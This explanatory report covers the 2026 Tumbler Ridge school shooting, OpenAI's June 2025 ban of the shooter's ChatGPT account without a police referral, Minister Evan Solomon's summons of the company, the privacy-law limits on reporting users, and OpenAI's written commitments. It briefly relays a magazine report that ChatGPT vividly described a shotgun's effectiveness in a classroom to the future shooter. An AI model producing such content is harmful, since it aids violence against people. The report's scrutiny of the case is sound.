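# Canada's AI minister summons OpenAI after the Tumbler Ridge shooting

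## What happened at Tumbler Ridge, and what did OpenAI know beforehand?

In February 2026 the Canadian government and OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, entered a public dispute over a mass shooting. An 18-year-old had killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account for violating its usage policy and considered telling the police, but decided against it. After the ban became public, Evan Solomon, the federal minister for artificial intelligence, called the company's senior safety team to Ottawa and would not rule out regulation. OpenAI responded with written commitments, and on 4 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to further steps in a call with Solomon.

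Much of the argument since then concerns what AI companies should do when a user's conversations look dangerous. That argument depends on what OpenAI knew in June 2025 and how it reached its decision. OpenAI has confirmed part of this. The rest comes from unnamed people who spoke to a newspaper, or from claims in lawsuits, and deserves less confidence.

### The shooting of 10 February 2026

Tumbler Ridge is a mining town in the Canadian Rockies, near the Alberta border and more than 1,000 kilometres northeast of Vancouver. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* puts its population at about 2,700; the 2021 census counted 2,399. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), Canada's federal police force, also serves as the town's local police.

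The shooter first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, which she had once attended. According to B.C. RCMP's *Tumbler Ridge fatal shootings* (2026), a news release from the following day, police received the first report from the school at about 1:20 p.m. Pacific time, and local officers arrived within two minutes and came under fire as they approached. Inside, they found the shooter dead from what appeared to be a self-inflicted injury. The release identified her as Jesse Van Rootselaar.

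Six people died at the school: a 39-year-old education assistant and five pupils, four aged 12 and one aged 13. *RCMP publicly confirm victims of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (B.C. RCMP, 2026) lists their names and those of the two victims at the home. Some reports give the toll as nine rather than eight because they include the shooter. The attack was the deadliest school shooting in Canada since the 1989 attack at the École Polytechnique in Montreal.

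Many news reports give the wrong number of injured. On the evening of the attack, B.C. RCMP's *Police Emergency Alert incident in Tumbler Ridge cancelled* (2026) reported that medical staff were assessing about 25 people for non-life-threatening injuries. Police also counted among the dead a wounded victim who was still alive. The next day's release corrected the death toll and added that staff at the local clinic had found "no discernible physical injuries" in the people taken there. Two people are known to have been seriously wounded, a 12-year-old girl and a 19-year-old woman, and both went to hospital by air ambulance. The girl suffered a permanent brain injury and stayed in hospital until October. The figure of 25 injured was still in the first reports about OpenAI ten days after the correction, including Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*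 (2026). Totals of 27 seem to come from adding the two wounded to the 25.

Local police already knew the shooter. Officers had gone to her home several times over mental-health concerns and had at one point removed guns, which they later returned to the lawful owner. Whether any of those guns were used in the attack is disputed. Three days after the attack, police stated in *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (B.C. RCMP, 2026) that they had never seized the main weapon from the school or the shotgun they believed she had used at the home. A court filing made public in November 2026 alleges that the RCMP had returned a gun she later used. A warning from OpenAI in June 2025 would therefore have reached a police force that had its own reasons to take it seriously.

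### What OpenAI has confirmed about June 2025

OpenAI's fullest statement in its own name is a letter to Solomon dated 26 February 2026. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described in the letter a process with an automated stage and a human one. An automated system first detected the ChatGPT account. OpenAI told reporters that it detected the account through its efforts to find abuse of ChatGPT, in this case for "furtherance of violent activities".

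The account then went to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policies and whether the account warranted a law enforcement referral. In a referral, OpenAI gives the police a user's account details and conversations on its own initiative. A policy violation is enough for a ban, but a referral requires evidence of danger to other people. In June 2025 OpenAI banned the user for breaking its policies but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for a referral.

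OpenAI has worded that threshold in two ways. In February, its spokespeople described it as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. O'Leary wrote that the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning", and its first public statements used nearly the same words. The difference could matter a good deal, because a reviewer looking for a plan will miss some people who pose a serious risk but haven't typed one out. By the time of the letter, the company had loosened its criteria on roughly this point, and O'Leary acknowledged that it would have referred the account under the newer rules.

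O'Leary also described only what the company "could see at that time". OpenAI did not find a second account until after the shooter's name became public. She does not explain in her letter what in the conversations counted for or against a referral, so outsiders cannot check the company's judgment against the material. *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the American magazine Mother Jones published what it described as the conversations, without disclosing its sources.

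The company did give a general reason for its high threshold. It told reporters that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause individuals and families.

### What rests on the Wall Street Journal's sources

The public learned of all this on 20 February 2026 from The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had imposed the ban and had considered going to the police. The more damaging details came from people the Journal described only as familiar with the matter.

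By their account, the posts that led to the ban spanned several days and alarmed employees. About a dozen staff members debated what to do. Some took the posts as a sign of possible real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The Journal reported, without naming a source for this point, that leaders decided not to.

OpenAI's admission that it considered a referral makes some kind of internal discussion very likely, and nothing in its statements that week or in O'Leary's letter contradicts the Journal's account. But the company's statements leave out how many people took part, what they recommended and who made the final decision. British Columbia went further when it sued OpenAI and Altman in September 2026. The province alleges that the safety team recommended contacting the police and that company leaders, including Altman, overruled it. This is one side's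 claim in a lawsuit, and it needs evidence before it can be treated as established.

The dispute affects what kind of mistake OpenAI made, if it made one. By the company's account, reviewers applied a rule and the case fell outside it, so the natural remedy is a better rule. If leaders rejected a warning from staff, a better rule might not have been enough, and it matters more who inside the company makes the decision. A possibility between these two is that the employees who wanted to call the police agreed that the case missed the threshold but thought the company should call anyway.

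Later evidence gives OpenAI's position a little support. In October 2026 American prosecutors charged a man in Washington State with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he and the shooter had discussed preparations in private messages from November 2025 until the day of the attack. Those messages began about five months after the ban, which fits OpenAI's statement that it saw no imminent plan in June. This does not settle whether the June conversations already showed a danger that police, with their knowledge of the household, could have acted on.

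### When OpenAI went to the police

OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the shooting. An RCMP spokesman confirmed the contact but did not give a date, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*.

The best evidence for the date comes from David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, whose chronology for reporters appears in CFJC Today's *Eby says it looks like OpenAI could have prevented 'horrific' Tumbler Ridge* (2026). By coincidence, OpenAI had meetings with his government about a possible office in the province on the day of the attack and the day after. It met the provincial minister of state for AI at around 1:30 p.m. on 10 February, about ten minutes after the first call from the school. It met Eby's principal secretary on 11 February, a couple of hours after police had named the shooter. On 12 February the company asked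 the principal secretary how to reach the RCMP.

Eby told reporters that OpenAI did not mention any cause for concern in either meeting, and that the time frame made him angry. The province said in a statement carried by Global News that when OpenAI asked for the police contact, it did not tell anyone in government that it might hold evidence about the shootings.

The complaint is weaker for the first meeting than for the second. On 10 February police had not yet released a name, so OpenAI could hardly have connected the attack to an account it had closed the previous June. By the second meeting the name had been public for a couple of hours. Eby's chronology does not show that the employees in the room knew about the ban, and a company with evidence in a murder investigation has good reason to take it to investigators before politicians. OpenAI has described its approach to the RCMP as proactive,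 and it did come eight days before the Journal's report. Still, the company had to ask the premier's office for a police contact two days after the shooting, which suggests it had no established channel to the force it had considered alerting in June.

Eby called the reports profoundly disturbing. In the same statement, the Government of British Columbia (2026) said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by digital companies, including AI companies.

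### The minister and the safety institute

The federal response fell to Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation. He is also responsible for the federal development agency for southern Ontario, according to his office's contact details in Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026). His portfolio is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry. Another minister, Gary Anandasangaree, is responsible for public safety, including policing.

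ISED also houses the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute (CAISI). After his call with Altman in March, Solomon said he would ask the institute to examine OpenAI's model and give his office technical advice. The government launched CAISI on 12 November 2024 with an initial C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). In one of its two research streams, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) manages grants to outside experts, and in the other, the National Research Council carries out projects that the government directs.

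Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing prepared for Solomon's use in Parliament, lists 13 government-directed projects, on subjects such as deepfake detection and the risks of autonomous AI agents, and ten under a CIFAR grant programme. It also mentions a memorandum of understanding with Cohere, a Canadian AI company. These two documents describe research, testing and advice. Neither mentions a power to inspect a company or order it to change its practices, and the institute's dealings with industry appear to depend on the companies' consent.

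CAISI's budget may not have grown since it was founded. The national AI strategy, which the law firm Blakes dates to 4 June 2026, includes C$50 million for the institute. But the consultancy Counsel Public Affairs traces that sum to the 2024 federal budget, which also provided the institute's founding money, so this may well be the same money.

### Timeline, June 2025 to 4 March 2026

- June 2025: OpenAI detects the shooter's account, reviews it and bans it, without a referral to police.
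- 10 February 2026: The shooter kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge and then herself.
- 11 February: Police name the shooter and correct the number of dead.
- 12 February: OpenAI asks the British Columbia government how to reach the RCMP.
- 20 February: The Wall Street Journal reports the ban and the staff debate.
- 21–22 February: Solomon contacts OpenAI over the weekend.
- 23 February: Solomon announces that he has called the company's safety team to Ottawa, the subject of The Canadian Press' *OpenAI safety reps summoned to Ottawa after B.C. mass shooting, minister says* (2026).
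- 24 February: Solomon and three other ministers meet OpenAI in the evening.
- 25 February: Solomon tells reporters that the meeting left him disappointed, as reported by Taylor (2026), in *AI minister 'disappointed' by OpenAI's response to enhancing safety after Tumbler Ridge*.
- 26 February: O'Leary sends Solomon the company's written commitments.
- 4 March: Solomon and Altman talk by video, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*. Altman agrees to several measures, including a report on new systems for identifying high-risk offenders, as described in paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026), and a review of previously flagged cases, which Solomon announced in a statement carried by Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

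## Why did the minister summon OpenAI, and did the company have to come?

Solomon called OpenAI to Ottawa to find out how the company decides when to tell police about a user. OpenAI did not have to come. Solomon said he had "summoned" its staff, but nothing suggests that there was a legal order.

### The announcement of 23 February

The Wall Street Journal's report came out on a Friday. Solomon issued a first statement the next afternoon, and he and his staff contacted OpenAI over the weekend. *Minister to meet with OpenAI about Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Taylor, 2026) quotes his remarks to reporters on Parliament Hill that Monday. He called the news "deeply disturbing" and said, "I have summoned the senior safety team from OpenAI in the United States". They would meet him in Ottawa the next day.

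Solomon wanted OpenAI to explain its safety protocols and its threshold for alerting police. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, described the purpose differently, writing that Solomon had summoned the executives to explain why they had not alerted police about the shooter. On the Monday, though, Solomon asked about the company's rules in general and not about that decision in particular.

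He gave a fuller reason on 30 April, reported in Lethbridge News Now's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* (2026). He said OpenAI had admitted failing to flag a threat, but "we don't understand what's in the black box of their enforcement threshold". The wording of the threshold was public by then, but outsiders cannot tell from a phrase such as "imminent and credible risk" what evidence reviewers look for or how much they need.

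On 23 February, Solomon would not say whether the government planned to regulate chatbots, only that "all options are on the table". He said he was working with colleagues in justice, public safety and Canadian Heritage, the department studying new protections for Canadians online. The government was already drafting privacy and online harms bills but had not decided whether they would cover chatbots, according to *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy* (Osman, 2026).

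### The minister's power to call a company

In Canada's Parliament, a summons normally comes from a committee. House of Commons Standing Order 108(1) lets committees send for persons, papers and records. They usually start with an invitation. If the witness declines, the committee may issue a summons, according to House of Commons guidance for witnesses.

A single politician has no power in the House of Commons to summon people and demand answers. Peter Milliken, its Speaker from 2001 to 2011, once ruled on a complaint from a member who had set up an informal group of MPs and wanted to question a government official. He said that only a properly constituted committee, not an individual member, could call an official and "insist on answers to questions". The ruling appears in the House's *Selected Decisions of Speaker Peter Milliken 2001*.

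That ruling concerned an ordinary MP and a public servant, so it does not directly settle what a minister can demand of a company. A particular statute could give a minister the power to compel attendance, but Solomon cited none when he announced the meeting. Both sides later described what amounted to an invitation, though refusing it would have been embarrassing. In his statement after the meeting, Solomon said it took place at his request, according to CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). In her letter two days later, O'Leary thanked him for "convening" it.

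A parliamentary committee would have had little more power than the minister to make staff based in the United States attend. Michel Bédard, a parliamentary lawyer, told MPs in June 2023 that the House and its committees can compel attendance only within Canada, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca (2023). That February, a committee clerk had said that someone abroad who received a summons "could completely ignore it", according to another transcript on openparliament.ca (2023).

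In May 2019, Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's two most senior executives, ignored a summons from the Commons ethics committee, according to the House of Commons' *ETHI Committee News Release* (2019). The committee responded with a motion to serve them with a formal summons if they entered Canada "for any purpose", according to its minutes (House of Commons, 2019). Defying that summons could have led to a finding of contempt, for which Parliament can in theory jail people. But such a finding would have needed a vote of the whole House and brought little practical penalty, as the Columbia Journalism Review pointed out at the time.

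Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, was surprised that OpenAI came without waiting for the law to compel it. She mentioned the Facebook precedent in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, which misdates it to 2021. She said attending was "good PR". Attending also carried a small legal risk, because a committee can enforce a summons against a foreign witness who is in Canada.

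### What the law said about going to the police

OpenAI had no general legal duty to report the shooter in June 2025. The main federal law on how businesses handle personal information is the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA, 2000). Regulators apply it to OpenAI. The federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts jointly investigated how the company handled personal information and published their conclusions in *PIPEDA Findings #2026-002* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026).

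Under section 7(3) of the act, a company "may disclose personal information without the knowledge or consent of the individual only if" one of the listed exceptions applies. Some exceptions require someone else to act first, such as a court issuing a warrant or a police force requesting the information and identifying its legal authority. OpenAI could not rely on those in June 2025 because the police did not know there was any information to request.

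Two exceptions allow a company to make the first move:

- Suspected offences, under paragraph 7(3)(d). A company may go to a government institution on its own initiative if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that what it holds concerns a breach of federal, provincial or foreign law. The breach must be one that "has been, is being or is about to be committed".
- Emergencies, under paragraph 7(3)(e). In "an emergency that threatens the life, health or security of an individual", a company may pass the information to anyone who needs it for that reason. It must then inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay, if that person is alive.

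The emergency exception is awkward to use when the user is the suspected danger, because the company would have to tell a possible attacker that it had reported them. The exception for suspected offences does not require the company to tell the user.

Both provisions allow disclosure but don't require it, so a company that could have used either and kept quiet has not broken PIPEDA. Global News' *Minister ‘disappointed’ in OpenAI, but why is AI regulation taking years?* (2026) makes the same point, although its paraphrase, that companies may disclose when they see a "risk of significant harm", is looser than the text of section 7(3).

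The privacy law's permissions to report users have limits. OpenAI's threshold in June 2025, "credible and imminent planning", was close to the statute's "about to be committed". A user who writes violent scenes for several days may not be committing an offence or presenting an emergency, and a company that reported every such user would risk breaking the law.

But PIPEDA probably did not stop OpenAI from reporting this user. The company did not cite a legal bar among its reasons for the high threshold, and by February its newer criteria would have led it to refer the same account. Parliament had not amended the act since March 2025, three months before the ban, so the company evidently thought the existing law allowed a referral.

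Canadian law does impose a duty to report in narrower fields. Doctors must report suspected child abuse, banks must report suspicious transactions, and internet providers must report child pornography they find on their systems, as Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, notes in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* PIPEDA allows for such duties with an exception for any disclosure "required by law", so Parliament could pass a separate statute requiring AI companies to report threats without rewriting section 7(3).

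As of February 2026, no clear legal framework required AI companies to alert authorities to dangerous behaviour, according to *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026). Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that each company sets its own policy, in an interview carried by the Saskatchewan radio station CKOM. She recalled that the government had floated some kind of police-reporting requirement in 2021, while considering online safety legislation, but did not act on it after heavy pushback.

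### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

Canada had come close to having a general AI law, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which Justin Trudeau's government introduced in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The bill passed second reading, the House's vote on its principle, in April 2023. A committee spent more than 30 meetings on it over the following year without finishing, according to the legislative record in the Parliament of Canada's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022).

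The bill died on 6 January 2025 with the prorogation of Parliament, which ends a session and its unfinished bills. C-27 would also have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules, so its failure left those unchanged, as DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) noted two days later. A separate online harms bill from 2024, which died before the 2025 election, would have required social media companies to protect children and to explain how they planned to reduce the risks on their platforms.

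After Tumbler Ridge, the lost AI act became evidence that Ottawa had been too slow. According to Global News, it would have required AI companies to monitor their platforms for safety concerns and misuse, and to take "proactive" measures against real-world harm. The act probably would not have changed what happened in June 2025. OpenAI's monitoring caught the account, and a requirement to monitor would not have determined whether the company should then call the police. The requirement for proactive measures might have covered that decision, depending on how regulators interpreted it.

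### Solomon's approach before the shooting

Solomon became Canada's first AI minister in 2025 and gave his first speech in the job on 10 June, the same month that OpenAI banned the shooter. He said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to a Canadian Press report carried by CKOM. He argued that international constraints on AI had not worked because neither the United States nor China wanted them, and that it would be a "waste of time" for Canada to act alone. His priorities were economic, including the growth of Canadian AI companies and wider use of the technology. He feared that rules that held back innovation could cause a "terrible productivity loss", according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*.

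He supported some regulation. His slogan was "light, tight, right", and he told a Toronto audience that Canada could not have "no regulation and have the Wild West", as CPA Ontario reported. In June he described Bill C-27 as "not gone". By the autumn he had decided against reviving the bill's AI act, though parts of it might survive in other legislation. BetaKit's *Evan Solomon teases new AI laws* reports that he promised a data privacy law with rules on deepfakes and children's sensitive data. The plans he described did not include reporting dangerous users to police.

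The summons was a clear change of tone for a minister who had wanted fewer warnings and was now publicly demanding answers from the best-known company in the industry. His method changed less. He asked for an explanation and let the company propose its own remedies, roughly as one would expect of a light-touch regulator. In April he was still urging caution about legislation, telling an audience that "hard cases make bad laws".

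Solomon had also said that his regulatory work would focus on protecting people's data, but a rule that made OpenAI hand more conversations to police would reduce the privacy of ChatGPT's users.

### The critics and the minister's leverage

Several critics saw the summons as a poor substitute for rules the government should already have made. Jennifer Raso, a law professor at McGill University, told Global News that calling people to Ottawa after a mass shooting "seems to be too little, too late". Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative MP, asked the government to be less reactive, and Don Davies, the interim leader of the New Democratic Party, called its pace "glacial". Michael Geist, who teaches internet law at the University of Ottawa, thought OpenAI's approach sounded reasonable, but told BetaKit that the public shouldn't need a minister to meet executives to learn a company's safety policies.

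The harshest criticism came before the summons, when the journalist Dale Smith, writing in Routine Proceedings' *Roundup* (2026), called Solomon's Saturday statement useless. Smith predicted that Solomon would neither block OpenAI from Canada nor fine it, because the minister had accepted the industry's argument that regulation stifles innovation.

The government replied that it was prepared to legislate. Solomon said bills were being prepared, including an update of PIPEDA, but gave no date. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said after the meeting that the government would make changes itself if OpenAI did not do so quickly. On 11 March the government's representative in the Senate, Pierre Moreau, said that Solomon was considering all options, including new legislation, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026). This is a better answer to the charge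 that the summons was empty than to the charge that the government was late, since Solomon had been promising privacy legislation for months.

Publicity was probably Solomon's strongest means of pressure. Most of the dead were children, and the premier of British Columbia was saying that OpenAI might have prevented the killings. The company had also been discussing an office in that province. Attending was a small burden, and refusing would have made the company look indifferent.

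The threat of a law was weaker but real. The government had bills in progress that it could extend to chatbots, as it did with Bill C-34 in June. But OpenAI had reason to doubt that a threat would become law, because the AI act and the online harms bill had failed. It also knew how the process worked. Andrew Clement, a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto, found that the government had consulted 216 businesses and industry groups on Bill C-27, including OpenAI, but only nine civil society groups. A commentary in The Tyee (2026) argues that, without regulation, OpenAI was behaving rationally by offering "the minimum viable response to political pressure".

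Blocking OpenAI's access to the Canadian market was the strongest penalty available to Ottawa, but also the hardest to impose. "All options" could be read to include it, but Solomon did not spell out any such step when he announced the meeting. Canada had recently dropped a planned tax on large technology companies to keep trade talks with the United States going, and President Trump had suspended the talks anyway over a television advertisement. Restricting ChatGPT would have penalised one of America's most prominent companies during that dispute.

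## What happened at the 24 February meeting, and why were ministers disappointed?

At the meeting in Ottawa on the evening of 24 February, OpenAI explained how it decides when to refer users to police but brought no new safety measures, which was the ministers' main complaint. Solomon made this complaint in a written statement that night and again to reporters the next morning, when the justice minister also threatened to act if the company did not. OpenAI called the meeting a frank discussion and said it had already changed its referral rules. Nearly everything public about the meeting comes from participants, and both sides had reasons to present it in their own favour.

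### Who attended

Ministers Solomon, Fraser, Anandasangaree and Marc Miller took part. Miller is the minister of identity and culture, and his department, Canadian Heritage, was preparing the online harms bill. O'Leary also thanked Taleeb Noormohamed, a parliamentary secretary (an MP who assists a minister).

OpenAI sent seven people to the meeting. *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) names only one of them, Chan Park, whom it calls the company's head of policy. Solomon had asked for the senior safety team, and *Canada to press OpenAI safety officials in wake of school shooting* (Reuters, 2026) also described a summons to the company's top safety officials. Policy executives deal with governments rather than review accounts, so whether Solomon got the people he asked for depends on who the other six were.

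### What the ministers asked about

Before meeting OpenAI that Tuesday, Solomon told reporters on his way into a cabinet meeting that he did not know the details of the shooter's posts and was not asking the company for them. "It's a criminal investigation," he said, according to The Canadian Press. Reporters asked Fraser how the government could tell what needed to change without that information. Fraser replied that police were gathering it and that there might be a chance to review it later. For the moment, he wanted to know more generally what kinds of conversations police were "currently blind to".

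The meeting therefore dealt with procedure. According to BetaKit, Solomon's statement listed three topics: how OpenAI identifies an "imminent and credible risk", how a case moves from automated detection to human review, and how the company handles referrals that may involve young people. The last was relevant to Tumbler Ridge because the shooter was 18 at the time of the attack and may have been 17 when OpenAI banned her.

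Ministers had good reason to leave the case itself to the police, because demanding evidence during a criminal investigation risks interfering with it. But this limited what they could learn. OpenAI might have missed the danger because its threshold was too strict, or because its reviewers misjudged a case that met it, and nobody can tell which without reading the conversations. Eby wanted more than the federal ministers did. He had asked for his own meeting with the company and said he wanted British Columbians "to know what they knew".

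Solomon went without that information for months. Mother Jones published the alleged conversations in September, and in one of them ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom. Solomon's office said he had not previously known of the specific conversations and that the magazine's report raised serious questions about how OpenAI had responded to warning signs (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*).

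### The complaint

Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026) quoted Solomon's statement at about 10:20 p.m. Ottawa time. He wrote that the ministers had expressed their disappointment "that no substantial new safety measures were presented". He said Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", and that internal review was not enough when public safety was at stake. OpenAI had told the ministers it would return shortly with more concrete proposals "tailored to the Canadian context".

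He explained the complaint more fully the next morning. According to Taylor, he had expected OpenAI to detail its escalation thresholds and safety protocols and to bring "some concrete solutions", but it had brought none.

In his public announcement on the Monday, the minister asked OpenAI to explain its protocols and threshold, as Osman reported, but did not ask for solutions. He may have asked for more in private over the weekend. On the Wednesday he told reporters, "we told this company we want to see some hard proposals", but did not say when they had told it. If OpenAI first heard this demand at the meeting, it could hardly have brought proposals.

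That is only a partial defence, because OpenAI had known about the attack for two weeks and had asked for a police contact on 12 February. It had reason to expect that Ottawa would want to know what would change. The company sent its written commitments two days after the meeting, so it could probably have offered at least an outline there.

Ministers differed on how well OpenAI had explained its existing rules. Anandasangaree said the company was co-operating with the investigation and had been transparent about its practices (Osman, 2026, *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings*). But he still saw "a lot of unanswered questions" and thought technology companies in general were doing too little about the information they hold. Solomon was harsher in April, when he called what OpenAI had told the ministers "disappointing and insufficient". Lethbridge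 News Now reported that remark alongside his March call with Altman, but the ministers he listed as present were those who attended in February, which suggests he was describing the earlier meeting.

### "Of course a failure occurred"

"Of course a failure occurred here," Solomon told reporters on the Wednesday. "I mean, look what happened." He would not discuss the details of the case or say whether OpenAI was culpable, because the RCMP was still investigating.

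This argument is weak. Any threshold short of reporting everyone will sometimes miss a person who goes on to kill, and a terrible result does not prove that OpenAI's decision was wrong when it was made. Geist told BetaKit that it would have been good to report the shooter's activity, but that "hindsight's hindsight". Solomon's view gained better support the following day, when O'Leary acknowledged that the company's newer criteria would have led to a referral, though this shows only that OpenAI had come to prefer a different rule.

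Prime Minister Mark Carney also spoke to reporters on 25 February, before his ministers had briefed him on the meeting. He recalled sitting with the families in Tumbler Ridge and said that anything anyone could have done to prevent the tragedy, or a future one, "must be done". The government would explore the matter "to the full lengths of the law", he said, and would be "very transparent about that process", according to Global News. He did not promise a new law, and "the full lengths of the law" could as easily refer to existing laws.

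### Fraser's warning

Fraser made the clearest threat, speaking outside the Liberal caucus meeting that Wednesday. He said the ministers had told OpenAI "in no uncertain terms" that they expected changes. He added that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes."

Fraser told Osman there were "systemic issues" with OpenAI's protocols, particularly with how it assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent. He said such assessments, "if properly administered", could prevent future tragedies. It is unclear from that phrase whether he objected to the rules or to how OpenAI applied them. Solomon was more definite and wanted the company to write a new policy on when it reports threats. Fraser also said that "trust is going to be earned", and that this would depend on what companies such as OpenAI changed.

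Fraser's warning did not mention a bill, but reporters took it as a threat to legislate. Carrier Management (2026), carrying a Reuters report, wrote that Ottawa would legislate the change. Solomon accepted that reading and told BetaKit (*OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*) that a law requiring companies to report to police would not conflict with his "light, tight, right" approach, and that he did not expect it to stifle innovation. He said the government's approach to regulating AI had not changed, but "the urgency has changed".

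The ministers agreed that any government action would focus on the threshold for going to police. They left most other things open:

- Which law. Osman's article says in its summary that ministers would make the changes through the planned privacy and online harms bills, but the government still had not decided whether either would cover chatbots.
- Which minister. Solomon was drafting the privacy bill and Miller the online harms bill, as Osman (2026), in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols*, reported the next day. Fraser, who delivered the warning, was in charge of neither.
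- What deadline. Fraser said "very quickly". Solomon expected to hear from OpenAI within days and promised more news of the government's own plans "in the coming weeks". Neither gave a date.
- What would count as enough. The ministers did not describe a threshold that would satisfy them, so OpenAI could not know when it had met the demand. Solomon welcomed the commitments it sent that week but said they lacked a detailed plan for carrying them out, according to Global News.
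- Which companies. The warning was directed at OpenAI, although a law would presumably apply to its competitors too. Solomon said the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their rules for going to police but intended to.

McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argued that handling chatbots and social media separately, under two ministers with different timetables, left a widening gap in the rules. It wanted an updated online harms act to cover chatbots. On 26 February, two days after the meeting, Canadian Heritage reconvened its expert panel on online safety.

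Taylor Owen, the centre's founding director and a member of that panel, objected to the whole tactic. He told Osman that regulation was needed "to ensure compliance, not to incentivize it". The ministers' tactic did produce written commitments within two days, faster than any bill could have passed, but the warning gave the government no way to enforce what OpenAI promised.

### OpenAI's account of the meeting

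On the Tuesday night, an OpenAI spokesperson told Global News that the company appreciated the "frank discussion" and had heard the ministers' message "loud and clear". The spokesperson said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards over the past several months, had changed its protocol for referring violent activity to police, and would follow up within days on further steps. OpenAI did not say what the changes were, and it did not respond on the Wednesday to requests for comment from several news organisations. O'Leary repeated much of the statement almost word for word in her letter.

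In both accounts, the ministers asked for more and OpenAI agreed to come back with it. The accounts differ on whether the company had already acted. Solomon complained that OpenAI offered no substantial new measures, while OpenAI pointed to changes it had made before the meeting. The most likely explanation is that the company described those earlier changes and offered nothing beyond them, in which case both accounts can be true.

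It is less clear how much the ministers heard about those earlier changes. The most important point, that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account, became public only with the letter. Solomon said the meeting did not cover the details of the case, so OpenAI may well not have told the ministers this. If it had, they could have asked when the company had changed its criteria and whether it had reviewed the accounts it had judged under the old ones.

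O'Leary wrote in her letter that OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police "per the request of the Ministers". So the ministers had made at least one specific request, which Solomon's statement doesn't mention. It was a practical request, since OpenAI had needed the premier's office to tell it how to reach the RCMP.

### Was it "fundamentally a human error"?

At a 30 April event in Ottawa about young people's views on AI, Miller gave a different explanation of what had gone wrong. Solomon, who was also speaking, pointed out that AI had flagged the shooter's account and that human assessors had chosen not to report it. Miller said he did not want to diminish "the tragedy and responsibility that OpenAI bears", but that people tended to see an "AI-alone mistake" when "at the end of the day it was fundamentally a human error", according to Lethbridge News Now.

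Miller was right that people made the referral decision, and his remark usefully corrects the idea that a chatbot had failed to raise the alarm.

"Human error" usually suggests that somebody slipped, but by OpenAI's own account, its reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning", did not find it, and followed the rule. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, so that it can refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. If it would now refer the same user's account to police, the fault lay largely in the threshold the company had set. The Wall Street Journal's sources instead say that employees urged a report and leaders decided against it. That would also be a human decision, but one made by the company's leaders rather than a careless reviewer.

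The remark also applies to only part of the case. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI already had a system meant to catch banned users who open new accounts, but that it missed the shooter's second account. That failure was at least partly technical. If the conversations in Mother Jones are genuine, ChatGPT's answers were also part of the problem, though Miller could not have known that in April.

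## What did OpenAI promise in writing, and what did the minister say was missing?

OpenAI made four commitments in the letter that O'Leary sent to Solomon on 26 February. It would keep strengthening its criteria for going to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian forces, point users in distress to local help, and get better at detecting people who return after a ban. The next day Solomon said he had not yet seen a detailed plan for carrying these out. The letter indeed contains no dates or targets, and OpenAI had already done some of the work it describes.

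### How the referral threshold changed

The longest of the four commitments concerns law enforcement referrals, and much of it explains a change that OpenAI had already made.

In June 2025, reviewers looked for "credible and imminent planning" of violence. O'Leary did not define the phrase, but she hinted at what reviewers expected to find when she wrote that a user "may not discuss the target, means, and timing" of an attack.

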